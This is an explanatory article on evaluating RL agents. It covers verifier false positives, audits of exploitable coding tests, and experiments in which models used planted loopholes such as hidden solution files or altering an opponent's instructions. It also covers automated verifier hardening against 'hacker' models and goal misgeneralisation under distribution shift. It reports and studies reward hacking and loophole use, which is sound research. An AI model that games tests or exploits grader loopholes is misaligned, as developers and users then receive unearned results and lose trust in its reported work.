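In the example, an accepted response now counts as about 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14, so correct responses average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Developers have to apply the correction after the group comparison, which would otherwise cancel it. The correction also magnifies chance variation when the denominator is small. A second method by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate, which developers can estimate by sending some rejected responses to another verifier.

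### Errors that repeat

These formulas assume that every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted, which is rarely true of a test suite. Suppose a model must write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts from 0 and looks for anything larger will pass every test, although it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The average false-positive rate across all tasks may be 10%, but for this program on this task it is 100%. More attempts don't average out the error, and the model can learn to repeat it.

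Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a faulty verifier depends less on how often it errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards on 40% of questions, and their model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without the inversion. However, a model from another family collapsed when they inverted only 30%.

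Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a deliberately flawed checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing a particular word. The model's accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with an accurate checker. When including the word earned the reward only half the time, the model did not learn to do it.

### Searching for wrong programs that pass

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for persistent errors in the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. Each problem has a description of a fault (the issue), a test suite and the project's own repair, which serves as the reference. The figures here come from the audit's third version (November 2026) because Rajan corrected several results after the first version appeared in June 2026.

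The audit covered 49 tasks from two projects:

1. A language model, the attacker, received the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference repair. It proposed up to three wrong repairs that it expected to pass.
2. Rajan ran the tests on the proposals in which the attacker had expressed high confidence.
3. A program compared each passing repair with the reference and discarded copies.
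4. Another model wrote a short script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. If the results differed from those of the reference on any input, the repair counted as an exploit.

The table shows the share of tasks with at least one exploit. The last column is the stricter measure. It counts only differences on an input that the issue describes, because two valid repairs may behave differently on inputs it doesn't mention.

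| Attacker | Any difference | Difference on an input from the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (average of three runs) | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 without the reference (average of three runs) | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The June version gave Claude Sonnet 4's share as 28.6%, but on three of the 14 tasks counted in that figure, the only passing "exploits" were effectively the reference repair. This error is easy to make, since 31% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's passing repairs matched the reference even when the model could not see it. Results also depend heavily on which model attempts the exploits, so a test suite that resists current models may still be exploitable by later ones.

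Rajan then compared these findings with the public results of 134 systems. The systems solved the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an exploit has to pass the tests, so a task that hardly any model can pass is unlikely to count as exploitable. Most of the gap is therefore not evidence that the systems benefited from weak tests. The attacker found some repair that passed the tests for 32 tasks, including all 28, and the gap for these 32 was almost the same, at 27.1 points. After allowing for this effect, the remaining gap was not statistically significant in a single run (p = 0.09), but it was when Rajan pooled three runs (p = 0.014).

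Wrong repairs also earn rewards when nobody asks for them. Rajan examined a public set of repair attempts that had been selected because they passed their tests, and that other researchers had used to train a coding model. Of 873 attempts, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on an input from the issue, and a model labelled 6.9% as wrong. In a newer set, the share was 2.3%. No person checked these labels.

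### Repairs need testing too

Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits and ran them on the reference repairs. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference, so adding the tests would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

A model judge also read the new tests and decided whether each one blocked its exploit. Across four versions of the procedure, it decided that 92 tests did. Rajan could check 61 of these decisions by running the test on both the reference and the exploit, and 30 were wrong. In 14, the test rejected the reference, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference and the exploit. In the version where nobody had run the tests on the reference first, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but only one was.

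Tests written by people can reject correct programs too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many working solutions. OpenAI had picked problems that were difficult for its model, so these percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, and the audit did not cover the 362 outside the sample.

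OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that tasks taken from real projects were often too strict, too vague or misleading. The LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes one user's separate check of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

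Engineers then spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro to make a second version. Rajan's attacker still found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from that version.

If tests like these supply the reward, every response scores 0 on a task that no correct response can pass, and the model learns nothing from that task. If a few responses happen to include the details the tests require, the model learns to guess those details.

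### Training models on a leaky suite

Rajan measured what test suites accept but did not train a model on them. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (July 2026) trained one using MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Each exercise has about three tests, to which a later project, MBPP+, added about 105.

Zhang trained two groups of models that differed only in the tests used to reward them. One group's reward came from the original, "leaky" tests, and the other's came from the additional tests alone. Both groups used the same coding model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same 250 exercises and matching random seeds, with five training runs of 400 steps per group. Both then took the same 292 new exercises, scored with the additional tests. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the design and the criterion for success before collecting the data. To meet that criterion, training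 with the leaky tests had to lower scores on the new exercises by less than 1.5 percentage points.

In training, the models with leaky tests received 8.37 points more reward than the other group. On the new exercises they scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower, so the experiment met the criterion. Both groups had improved on the original model.

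Before training, Zhang predicted which exercises would give undeserved rewards. The original model wrote 16 responses to each exercise, and Zhang calculated what share of the responses that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. On exercises where this check found any such failures, 45.9% of the rewarded responses during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. The check takes little computation, and a developer can use it to repair the worst test suites first. The 18 worst suites accounted for about half of all false positives.

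But some of those suites were not at fault. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 false positives from the main experiment and found that about 48% contained incorrect programs. In most of the rest, the additional tests were faulty. For example, they rejected correct code or used inputs that the exercise did not allow.

The leak apparently did so little harm because the models didn't learn to exploit it. About 15% of rewarded responses were false positives in both the first and the last quarter of training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes. On the exercise that produced the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. The models found nothing like the single word that worked on every task in the study by Egashira and colleagues.

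The undeserved rewards were distributed similarly in two other model families. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and found no growth in false positives, although the test was too weak in one family to rule out a moderate increase. All these models were small and wrote short programs without using tools. A larger model that works on whole software projects may well find a loophole that many tasks share.

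Scores on new exercises would also miss some kinds of damage. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that reward hacking learned in coding tasks can lead to broader misalignment, in which the model also acts against its developers' intentions in other situations. Zhang points out that the wrong programs in the leaky-suite experiment look like honest attempts rather than cheating, so they may not have this effect, but the experiment did not test for it.

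### What the reward record cannot reveal

Zhang could count false positives only because a second test suite existed. In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that developers generally need outside information of this kind.

Two situations can have the same model and the same verifier but differ in whether all the accepted responses are correct. Because the rewards depend only on the verifier's verdicts, training produces the same responses, rewards and changes to the model in both. A monitor that uses only this record will therefore raise the alarm equally often whether or not some accepted responses are wrong, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

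Even if we know that a grader makes errors, we can't tell from the record whether any particular accepted response is correct, because the record fits both a situation in which it is correct and one in which it is wrong. Adjusting the training without outside information also can't guarantee an improvement, since a change that makes wrong responses rarer in one situation makes correct responses rarer in the situation where the correct and wrong responses are swapped.

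This result is about guarantees and assumes the monitor has no other knowledge of what counts as correct. A programmer who notices that a program ignores negative numbers does have such knowledge, so reading the responses can help even though collecting more rewards from the same verifier cannot.

Average reward can also rise while the model gets worse. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of correct responses is then p(1 − q), assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct one. If p rises from 50% to 80% while q rises from 20% to 60%, correct responses fall from 40% to 32%. In general, correctness falls whenever

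$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change.

### Audits of correctness

The extra information can come from audits, in which someone finds out whether a sample of accepted responses is really correct. Moya and colleagues use the results to correct the training:

1. They calculate which change to the model would make the wrong responses found in the audit less likely.
2. They remove any part of this change that would speed up or slow down the rise in the acceptance rate.
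3. They add what is left to the normal training update.

Because the total number of accepted responses keeps rising as before, any probability that wrong responses lose goes to correct ones.

One experiment tested audits of a verifier's accepted responses, using a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint would pass the check. The model had already seen examples of copied hints. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With an audit of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with an audit of a random quarter, 95.2% were correct.

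This loophole worked on every prompt, which helps explain why the damage was much greater than in Zhang's experiment. The experiment also had perfect audit labels. The proof requires audits that cover all the wrong responses the model might have accepted, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. Few developers could be sure of meeting either condition, although the result from auditing a quarter of the responses suggests that incomplete audits can be enough.

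A developer can use an audit to estimate how many rewards are undeserved, even without correcting the training. If 300 randomly chosen accepted responses are all correct, the formula for runs without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The developer has to repeat the audit as the model improves, because the grader may miss more of a stronger model's errors. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a judge without a reference answer caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one.

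### Fuzzing a verifier

Testers can also look for errors in a verifier before training begins by giving it many altered responses. For example, they can rewrite a correct answer in mathematically equivalent forms, all of which an answer checker should accept. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of this kind in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Changing a checker's settings can therefore affect the false-negative rate as much as switching to a different checker.

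Testers can look for false positives by damaging a correct result and checking whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan did this for 40 scientific tasks whose graders check outputs such as estimated values or reconstructed maps. A program made 780 wrong outputs by scaling the reference outputs, adding noise, shuffling rows or deleting values, then ran each one through the grader. Five graders accepted at least one wrong output. Four allowed too much numerical error, and the fifth did not check some of the values.

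A language model that spent up to an hour attacking each task had found nothing wrong with four of these five graders and had not finished the fifth. An attacker looks for a shortcut to the reward, while a program that systematically damages the outputs also reveals loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads. But the program tries only the kinds of damage the tester thought of.

In another study from the review, researchers searched for short pieces of text that would make a model judge accept a wrong response. The texts they found raised the false-positive rate above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Further training on these texts made the judge more resistant, but a new search found others that still worked in 9% to 31% of cases.

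### Planting a loophole on purpose

The methods so far test the verifier, but developers also want to know whether a model will use a loophole it finds. This is hard to establish if they first have to decide what counts as cheating in each transcript. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this problem by planting the loopholes themselves. They gave models text-based games and added a simulated file system that held, for example, a hidden solution file or game code with a deliberate bug. In two-player games, the model could also read or alter its opponent's instructions. The program around the game detects the use of a loophole without a judge.

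Each of the 12 models tested played three games in a row. The table shows how often selected models used each kind of loophole at least once in the three games.

| Model | Hidden solution | Bug in the game | Reading the opponent's instructions | Altering them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
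| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

A model that leaves one loophole alone may readily use another, so its result on one kind of test is a poor guide to its results on the others. The samples are small, however. The bugs column is based on 25 series of games per model, so GPT-5.4's 28% is seven series.

In further experiments with five of the models, the models used loopholes more often as the games became harder. Forbidding loopholes reduced their use but did not stop it. When models played ten games in a row with the earlier ones in memory, a model that had used the hidden solution in one game nearly always used it again.

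The automatic detection is reliable but crude. Opening the hidden file counts as a hack even if the model was only looking around and didn't use the answer. A low hack rate can also mean that the model didn't find the loophole or that it recognised the test.

### Hardening verifiers automatically

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used an automated method to search for and repair loopholes in tasks where an agent works on a computer.

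1. A program moves the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't edit, and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.
2. One language model, the hacker, reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a second model, the fixer, proposes a repair.
4. The repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer must find that it doesn't weaken the test, known honest solutions must still pass, and a new agent must still be able to complete the task from the original instructions.
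5. The hacker then attacks the repaired verifier, and the loop continues until it finds nothing more or the budget runs out.

The hacker and fixer were weaker than the models used in the final evaluation, to test whether today's models can prepare verifiers for stronger successors. The table shows the results on 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark, with Claude Opus 5 as the evaluator. It also includes a simpler method, in which the fixer made a single repair after seeing up to 15 successful attacks.

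| Verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Successful attacks | Successful attacks with sight of the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Single repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Single repair, without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier prevented more than half of the ordinary attacks but hardly any by an attacker who could read the verifier's code. The single repair without checks blocked more attacks than the one with checks but also rejected more honest work. After the full loop, an attacker who could read the verifier's code still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts.

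A model judge decided which successes were genuine hacks, and Rajan's results are a reason to confirm such verdicts by running the programs where possible. The attackers were also explicitly told to cheat. A model in training isn't told to cheat and usually can't read the verifier's code, but it makes far more attempts and is rewarded each time one works. These percentages therefore don't predict how often it would find a loophole.

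## Does behaviour hold when conditions differ from training?

Even with a sound reward, an agent may learn behaviour that works only under its training conditions. To check for this, a tester freezes the policy, runs it under new conditions and measures its zero-shot generalisation, meaning its performance before any further learning. (The next section covers how agents recover by learning from the new conditions.)

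An agent can still learn after its network's weights are frozen. A policy with a memory can use what happened in earlier episodes, and so can a language model if its earlier attempts are still in its context. The tester therefore also has to clear the memory or context before each episode.

### The generalisation gap

Testing an agent on new versions of a task requires many versions, and writing them by hand is slow. With procedural generation, a program builds each version, or level, from a random number. For the parking car, this number could determine the width of the lanes, the number of rows and which slots are occupied. The same number always produces the same car park, so the tester can keep some of them out of training:

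1. Generate 1,000 car parks and set 200 of them aside.
2. Train the agent on the other 800.
3. Freeze the policy and run it in both sets.

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two results:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{training levels}}(\pi) - J_{\text{held-out levels}}(\pi)$$

Here J is the average return or success rate of policy π. If the car's success rate is 95% in the training car parks and 80% in the others, the gap is 15 percentage points. The tester should report both rates, because a policy that succeeds in only 5% of episodes in both sets has a gap of zero.

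A large gap suggests that the agent has partly memorised its training levels. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun in 2019 to measure this. It is a platform game with computer-generated levels, in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. They found that agents overfitted even to large sets of training levels, doing much better on those than on new ones. The same group's later Procgen benchmark applied the idea to a collection of games. For language models, the 292 new exercises in Zhang's experiment with leaky tests served a similar purpose.

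However, held-out levels come from the same generator as the training levels. If the generator makes only dry car parks, a small gap shows that the agent can cope with new layouts but not that it can cope with rain. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) also criticise such benchmarks for lacking a clear measure of how much the test levels differ from the training levels. Without one, gaps of 15 points on one benchmark and 30 on another don't show which agent generalises better.

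### Five things that can change

To test conditions that the generator doesn't cover, the tester has to decide what to change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often describe a method as robust to distribution shift after testing only a few kinds of change. They divide one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into five factors:

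$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

The environment is in state s, the agent receives observation o and takes action a, the environment moves to state s′, and the agent earns reward r. The first factor matters separately only at the start of an episode, because every later state follows from the previous step. A distribution shift is a change in at least one of the factors. The table gives an example of a change in each factor, in the same order.

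| What changes | Example for the parking car |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The slots are narrower than any in training |
| Observation | A technician refits the camera at a slightly different angle |
| Execution of the policy | The network runs on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers, which alters some steering angles |
| Dynamics | Rain makes the car slide further when it brakes |
| Reward | The operator starts deducting points for touching a painted line |

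The last row differs from the others because a frozen policy doesn't respond to a new reward. The car will touch the line as often as before, and only its score will fall. This test shows whether the old behaviour is still what the operator wants.

Some differences don't count as shifts. Pedestrians crossing the car park constantly change the scene, but the dynamics stay the same unless the rules the pedestrians follow change between training and testing, for example if they start to run. Further training may also take the car into corners it never used to visit, but this comes from a change in the policy, not the environment.

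The boundaries between the five categories are partly a matter of convention. Wibowo and colleagues treat the colour of a wall as part of the scene, so repainting it changes the starting state. A tinted camera lens changes the observation, even if the resulting image looks much the same. They count a disturbance to a command the agent has already issued as a change in dynamics.

A developer who monitors the agent's observations during use can still miss such changes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and sees the correct side through its camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and someone has mirrored the camera image. The camera still shows "left" 70% of the time, so the statistics of the first images are unchanged even though two of the five factors are different. The fault may become visible only when the agent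 moves and the image shifts the wrong way.

The same categories apply to a language-model agent that repairs software. It may start with an unfamiliar kind of project or receive a tool's results in a new format. Its provider may switch to a compressed version of the model, which changes how the policy is executed. An update may change what a command does, and users may begin to prefer short repairs to thorough ones.

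### Robustness to one change says little about another

The evidence comes mainly from older experiments that Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed in 2026. One experiment, from the benchmark Robust Gymnasium (Gu and colleagues, 2025), used PPO, a common training algorithm, to train HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The table shows the average return under random noise with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.15. Without noise, the return was 5,751.

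| Where the noise was | Noise of 0.10 | Noise of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, during testing | 901 (−84%) | 616 (−89%) |
| Actions, during testing | 3,790 (−34%) | 3,072 (−47%) |
| Rewards, during training only | 6,812 (+18%) | 6,351 (+10%) |

A developer who had tested the runner only with noisy actions would have expected a loss of about a third and badly underestimated the loss from noisy sensors. But these figures don't show that agents are generally more sensitive to errors in observations than in actions, because noise of 0.10 may be a much larger error for a sensor than for a motor.

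Unlike the other rows, the last row compares policies that were trained differently and then run without noise. It doesn't show how a fixed policy performs when the reward changes, and some of the improvement may be variation between training runs.

RL-ViGen (Yuan et al., 2023) tests agents that learn from camera images. In one group of tasks, a simulated robot hand manipulates objects. The table shows the success rates of five training methods in the original scene and under the more severe version of each of three changes.

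| Method | Original scene | New colours | Moving background and lights | New camera position and angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 37% | 34% | 13% |
| SVEA | 51% | 23% | 20% | 10% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Of these methods, PIE-G did best with new colours and SGQN with a new camera view, so the choice between them depends on which change the developer expects. Results in the original scene were a poor guide to results under changed conditions. VRL3 had the highest success rate in the original scene but never succeeded with new colours, even in the milder version of the test. Mild tests can also miss a weakness. With a slightly different camera view, PIE-G succeeded in 71% of episodes and SGQN in 73%, and the difference between them appeared only with the larger change.

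Results can vary as much within one of the five categories. Wibowo and colleagues classify both new weather and new road layouts in RL-ViGen's driving task as changes in the starting state. SVEA had a return of about 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather, but only 22 in severely different weather and 3 on new road layouts. Of these three changes in the starting state, SVEA was robust only to the mildly different weather.

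The percentage of return that an agent loses can be misleading too, because an agent that loses a smaller percentage can still perform worse. In the most severe weather, a method called SRM scored 45 and another called DrQ scored 23, even though SRM's return had fallen 51% from 92 in training and DrQ's had fallen 40% from 38.

Wibowo and colleagues had no exact scores for the original conditions in RL-ViGen, so their reanalysis uses estimates read off published graphs for the last 10% of training. The percentage losses and the "original scene" column above are therefore approximate, but the scores under changed conditions are the published ones. The reanalysis did not include tests of statistical significance. "Severe" has no common scale, so the sizes of the severe camera and colour changes can't be compared. Some tests combined several changes, so their scores don't show how much each one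 lowered performance.

Wibowo and colleagues also classified the experiments in 11 other studies of robustness and adaptation. None of the 11 changed how the agent observes its environment or how the policy runs on its hardware. Wibowo and colleagues chose these studies as illustrations, so other studies may well have tested both kinds of change. A developer who plans to compress a network or replace a sensor should check whether anyone has tested the method under that change.

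### Losing the ability or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent that scores badly under new conditions may have lost the ability to do the task, or it may be as skilful as before but pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. The second problem is called goal misgeneralisation.

The best-known example uses CoinRun. In its usual levels, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that were trained on such levels and then tested with the coin somewhere else. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but often ignored the coin.

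The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent earned it only for reaching the coin. A correct reward distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same reward in every training level, so training gave the agent no reason to prefer the first. Held-out levels from the same generator would not have exposed the problem, because the coin is at the far right in those too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) notes that generating varied levels doesn't prevent this kind of misalignment.

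To tell the two problems apart, the tester has to record how an agent fails, not just whether it does. An agent that falls into the first pit has lost its ability to play, while one that reaches the end without the coin can still play. The difference matters for safety because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck. The two problems also need different fixes. More practice at jumping won't help the CoinRun agent, but training it on levels with the coin in other places might.

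The Atari game Pong provides an example of lost ability. Two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two are nearly always at a similar height. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues (2024), who found that agents used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agents seemed to be following the game properly. The researchers could see the dependence only when they hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

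Blüml and colleagues repeated this test with several agents. They had no access to the source code, so they altered the game's memory while it was running. They used the memory cell that holds the ball's horizontal speed to detect when the ball was moving towards the agent. Whenever it was, they overwrote the opponent's height with its previous value, so that the opponent stood still. The ball was as visible as before and moved in the same way, but the score of an agent trained with PPO fell from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. The agent's goal was probably still to return the ball, in the sense that its training had favoured doing so, but it had lost the cue it relied on.

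### When the game becomes easier

A lower score under new conditions doesn't always show a fault in the agent, because the new conditions may be harder for any player. Blüml and colleagues therefore built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations of Atari games, most of which should be no harder than the originals. They took most of the agents they tested from public collections and trained the rest themselves. Most of the agents had trained on 200 million frames of one original game, about 39 days of continuous play. None was trained further before being tested on the variations.

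They also recruited people online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes to get a score, then played a variation for 15 minutes. The table shows some of the scores before and after the change. IMPALA is another training algorithm, and the agent trained with it had a larger network than most of the others.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
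|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: the cars on the road to be crossed have stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

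People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and by more in Ms. Pac-Man. Most agents did much worse in most of the variations. IMPALA was the most robust of the standard agents, and its average over a wider set of 17 games stayed above the level of expert human players. It still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

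To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score R of a player that acts at random, since a variation can also change how easily points come:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{\lvert M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}} \rvert}$$

In Pong, a random player scores −20.6 in both versions. By this formula, the PPO agent's score fell by 85% and people's rose by 55%, but people started so close to the random score that the 55% was an improvement of only three points. The uncertainty ranges for people's scores before and after the change also overlap. After the change, people and the agent played about equally badly. Freeway is much stronger evidence. With the cars stopped, people scored 36 and three of the six standard agents scored 0.

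The comparison also favours people in one respect. They played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and could keep learning during the 15 minutes that counted, while the agents could not. Some of the improvement in people's scores may therefore come from practice rather than the easier game. A second group that kept playing the original for the same time would have shown how much. The groups were also small, with at least eight people per game, and the paper gives the total number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.

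Kangaroo shows why a tester should look at how the agent earned its points. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her joey, but she also scores by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues report that agents prioritised fighting over rescuing the joey, and that these agents scored 0 when the monkeys were removed. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, but at least part of the fault lies in using the score as the reward, as with the boat in CoastRunners, because the original game did award points for punching.

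Giving agents a simpler view of the game solved some of these problems but not others. One version of PPO received black-and-white images that showed only where the objects were. Its scores hardly changed when the game's colours did, staying at 96 in Boxing and going from 259 to 256 in Breakout. But in Freeway it still depended on moving traffic, scoring 33 in normal traffic and 0 when all the cars were stopped.

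These results show that a high score in a game is weak evidence that an agent will cope with small changes to that game. The results do not fully support the paper's title. Each agent had learned a single game from scratch, so the results may not generalise well to systems with broader training.

### Is it best to train under the conditions of use?

Bono and colleagues found that when new conditions cause an agent trouble, training it under those conditions isn't always the best remedy. They compare this to learning tennis, where a beginner may master the strokes sooner in a calm indoor hall than outside in the wind.

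Researchers wrote small versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout and calculated the probability of every possible move from one state to another. They then added a small random number to each probability and rescaled the results to sum to 1. As a result, pieces occasionally jumped to places they could not normally reach. In other variations, the researchers changed how the ghosts in Pac-Man or the opponent's paddle in Pong behaved. Altogether they had 60 environments.

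The researchers then compared two types of agent in the same noisy game, averaging the results over 500 agents of each type. One type had trained in that game, and the other had trained in the original game without noise. Each agent trained for 1,000 episodes.

In the hardest of the three Pac-Man mazes, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained with it. This held at both noise levels, with two learning algorithms and with two ways of choosing exploratory actions. Bono and colleagues call this the indoor-training effect, and they also found it in several of their other environments, including some in which they had changed the ghosts or the paddle.

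A plausible explanation is that random jumps make it harder for an agent to learn what its own actions do. The effect depended on which situations the agents had explored. When both types of agent had tried much the same actions in the same states, those trained without noise did as well or better. Training with noise was better when the noise had led agents to situations that never came up in the game without it. For the parking car, this would mean that a calm car park is good enough for learning to steer, but a car that wind sometimes pushes over the kerb also needs practice at getting back.

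Both types of agent still scored lower when there was more noise. With 500 agents of each type, even a small difference is statistically significant, so the p-values below 0.001 that Bono and colleagues report don't show that the advantage was large. The main experiments used simple agents that store a separate value for every action in every state, which a robot with a camera can't do.

The HalfCheetah results suggest that noise can also help during training, since the runners trained with noisy rewards scored higher than the one trained without. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they involve noise in different factors and different tasks. A developer who expects noise in use can train one policy with it and another without, then run both under the expected noise. If both score badly, the conditions may be harder, but if one does well, the other's failures were at least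 partly avoidable.

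## How well does an agent recover after conditions change?

If a car parked by an agent with a frozen policy skids in the rain, it will keep skidding for as long as the rain lasts. An agent that keeps learning during use may brake earlier after a few hundred wet episodes. Researchers call this adaptation, meaning recovery through experience gained after the change. However, the car may crash many times before the agent improves, and by then the agent may have forgotten how to park on dry ground.

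Some agents adapt by using memory while their weights stay fixed. Wibowo and colleagues cite RL² as an example. This network plays several episodes in the same maze and can use its memory of the first to take a shorter route in the next.

### Measuring a recovery

Suppose a tester tracks the car's success rate and makes it rain from episode 251 onwards. Wibowo and colleagues describe what happens next with several measurements, including these four:

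- the immediate loss, which is the difference between the last measurement before the change and the first one after it, before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions
- the lowest point within a fixed window after the change, such as 150 episodes
- the recovery time, which is the number of episodes from the change until performance reaches a chosen target, counted at or after the lowest point
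- the end performance, which is the last measurement in the window.

The recovery time is 0 if performance never falls below its earlier average or never falls below the target. If performance falls below both and does not reach the target within the window, the recovery time is the length of the window.

Agents can rank differently on these measurements. One car may drop from 90% to 30% and be back at 90% after 50 episodes, while another drops to 80% and stays there. The first ends with better performance but has a much worse lowest point, and the lowest point matters more if each failure could injure someone.

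Once an agent is in use, the tester isn't told when conditions change, but can compare average performance in adjacent time windows and look for a drop larger than a set threshold. The drop shows when performance fell, but not why.

### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues also combine several measurements into one number, the shift adaptation score. They first put performance on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A success rate is already on this scale. For other measures, the tester chooses lower and upper limits. With limits of −1,000 and 0, for example, a return of −100 becomes 0.90.

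Let Z_pre and Z_post be the average performance before and after the change. The first step moves the later average part of the way towards the earlier one:

$$Z_{\text{final}} = Z_{\text{post}} + w\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}}), \qquad w = \frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}$$

The score then combines this value with the end performance Z_end, the lowest point Z_min, the recovery time T_rec and the length of the window H_post:

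$$\text{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,\bigl(1-(Z_{\text{end}}-Z_{\text{min}})\bigr)\,(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

The top of the fraction measures how well the agent performed, and the bottom is a penalty for slow recovery.

For example, an agent might average 0.90 before the change and 0.60 after it. After the change, it might fall as low as 0.30 and end at 0.80, without ever reaching the target of 0.90.

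1. The adjusted average is 0.60 + (0.40 / 1.40) × 0.30, or about 0.686.
2. The top of the fraction is √(0.686 × 0.80), or about 0.741.
3. The agent missed the target, so T_rec / H_post is 1. It gained 0.50 from its lowest point, so the bottom is 1 + 1 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1.10.
4. The score is 0.741 / 1.10, or about 0.67.

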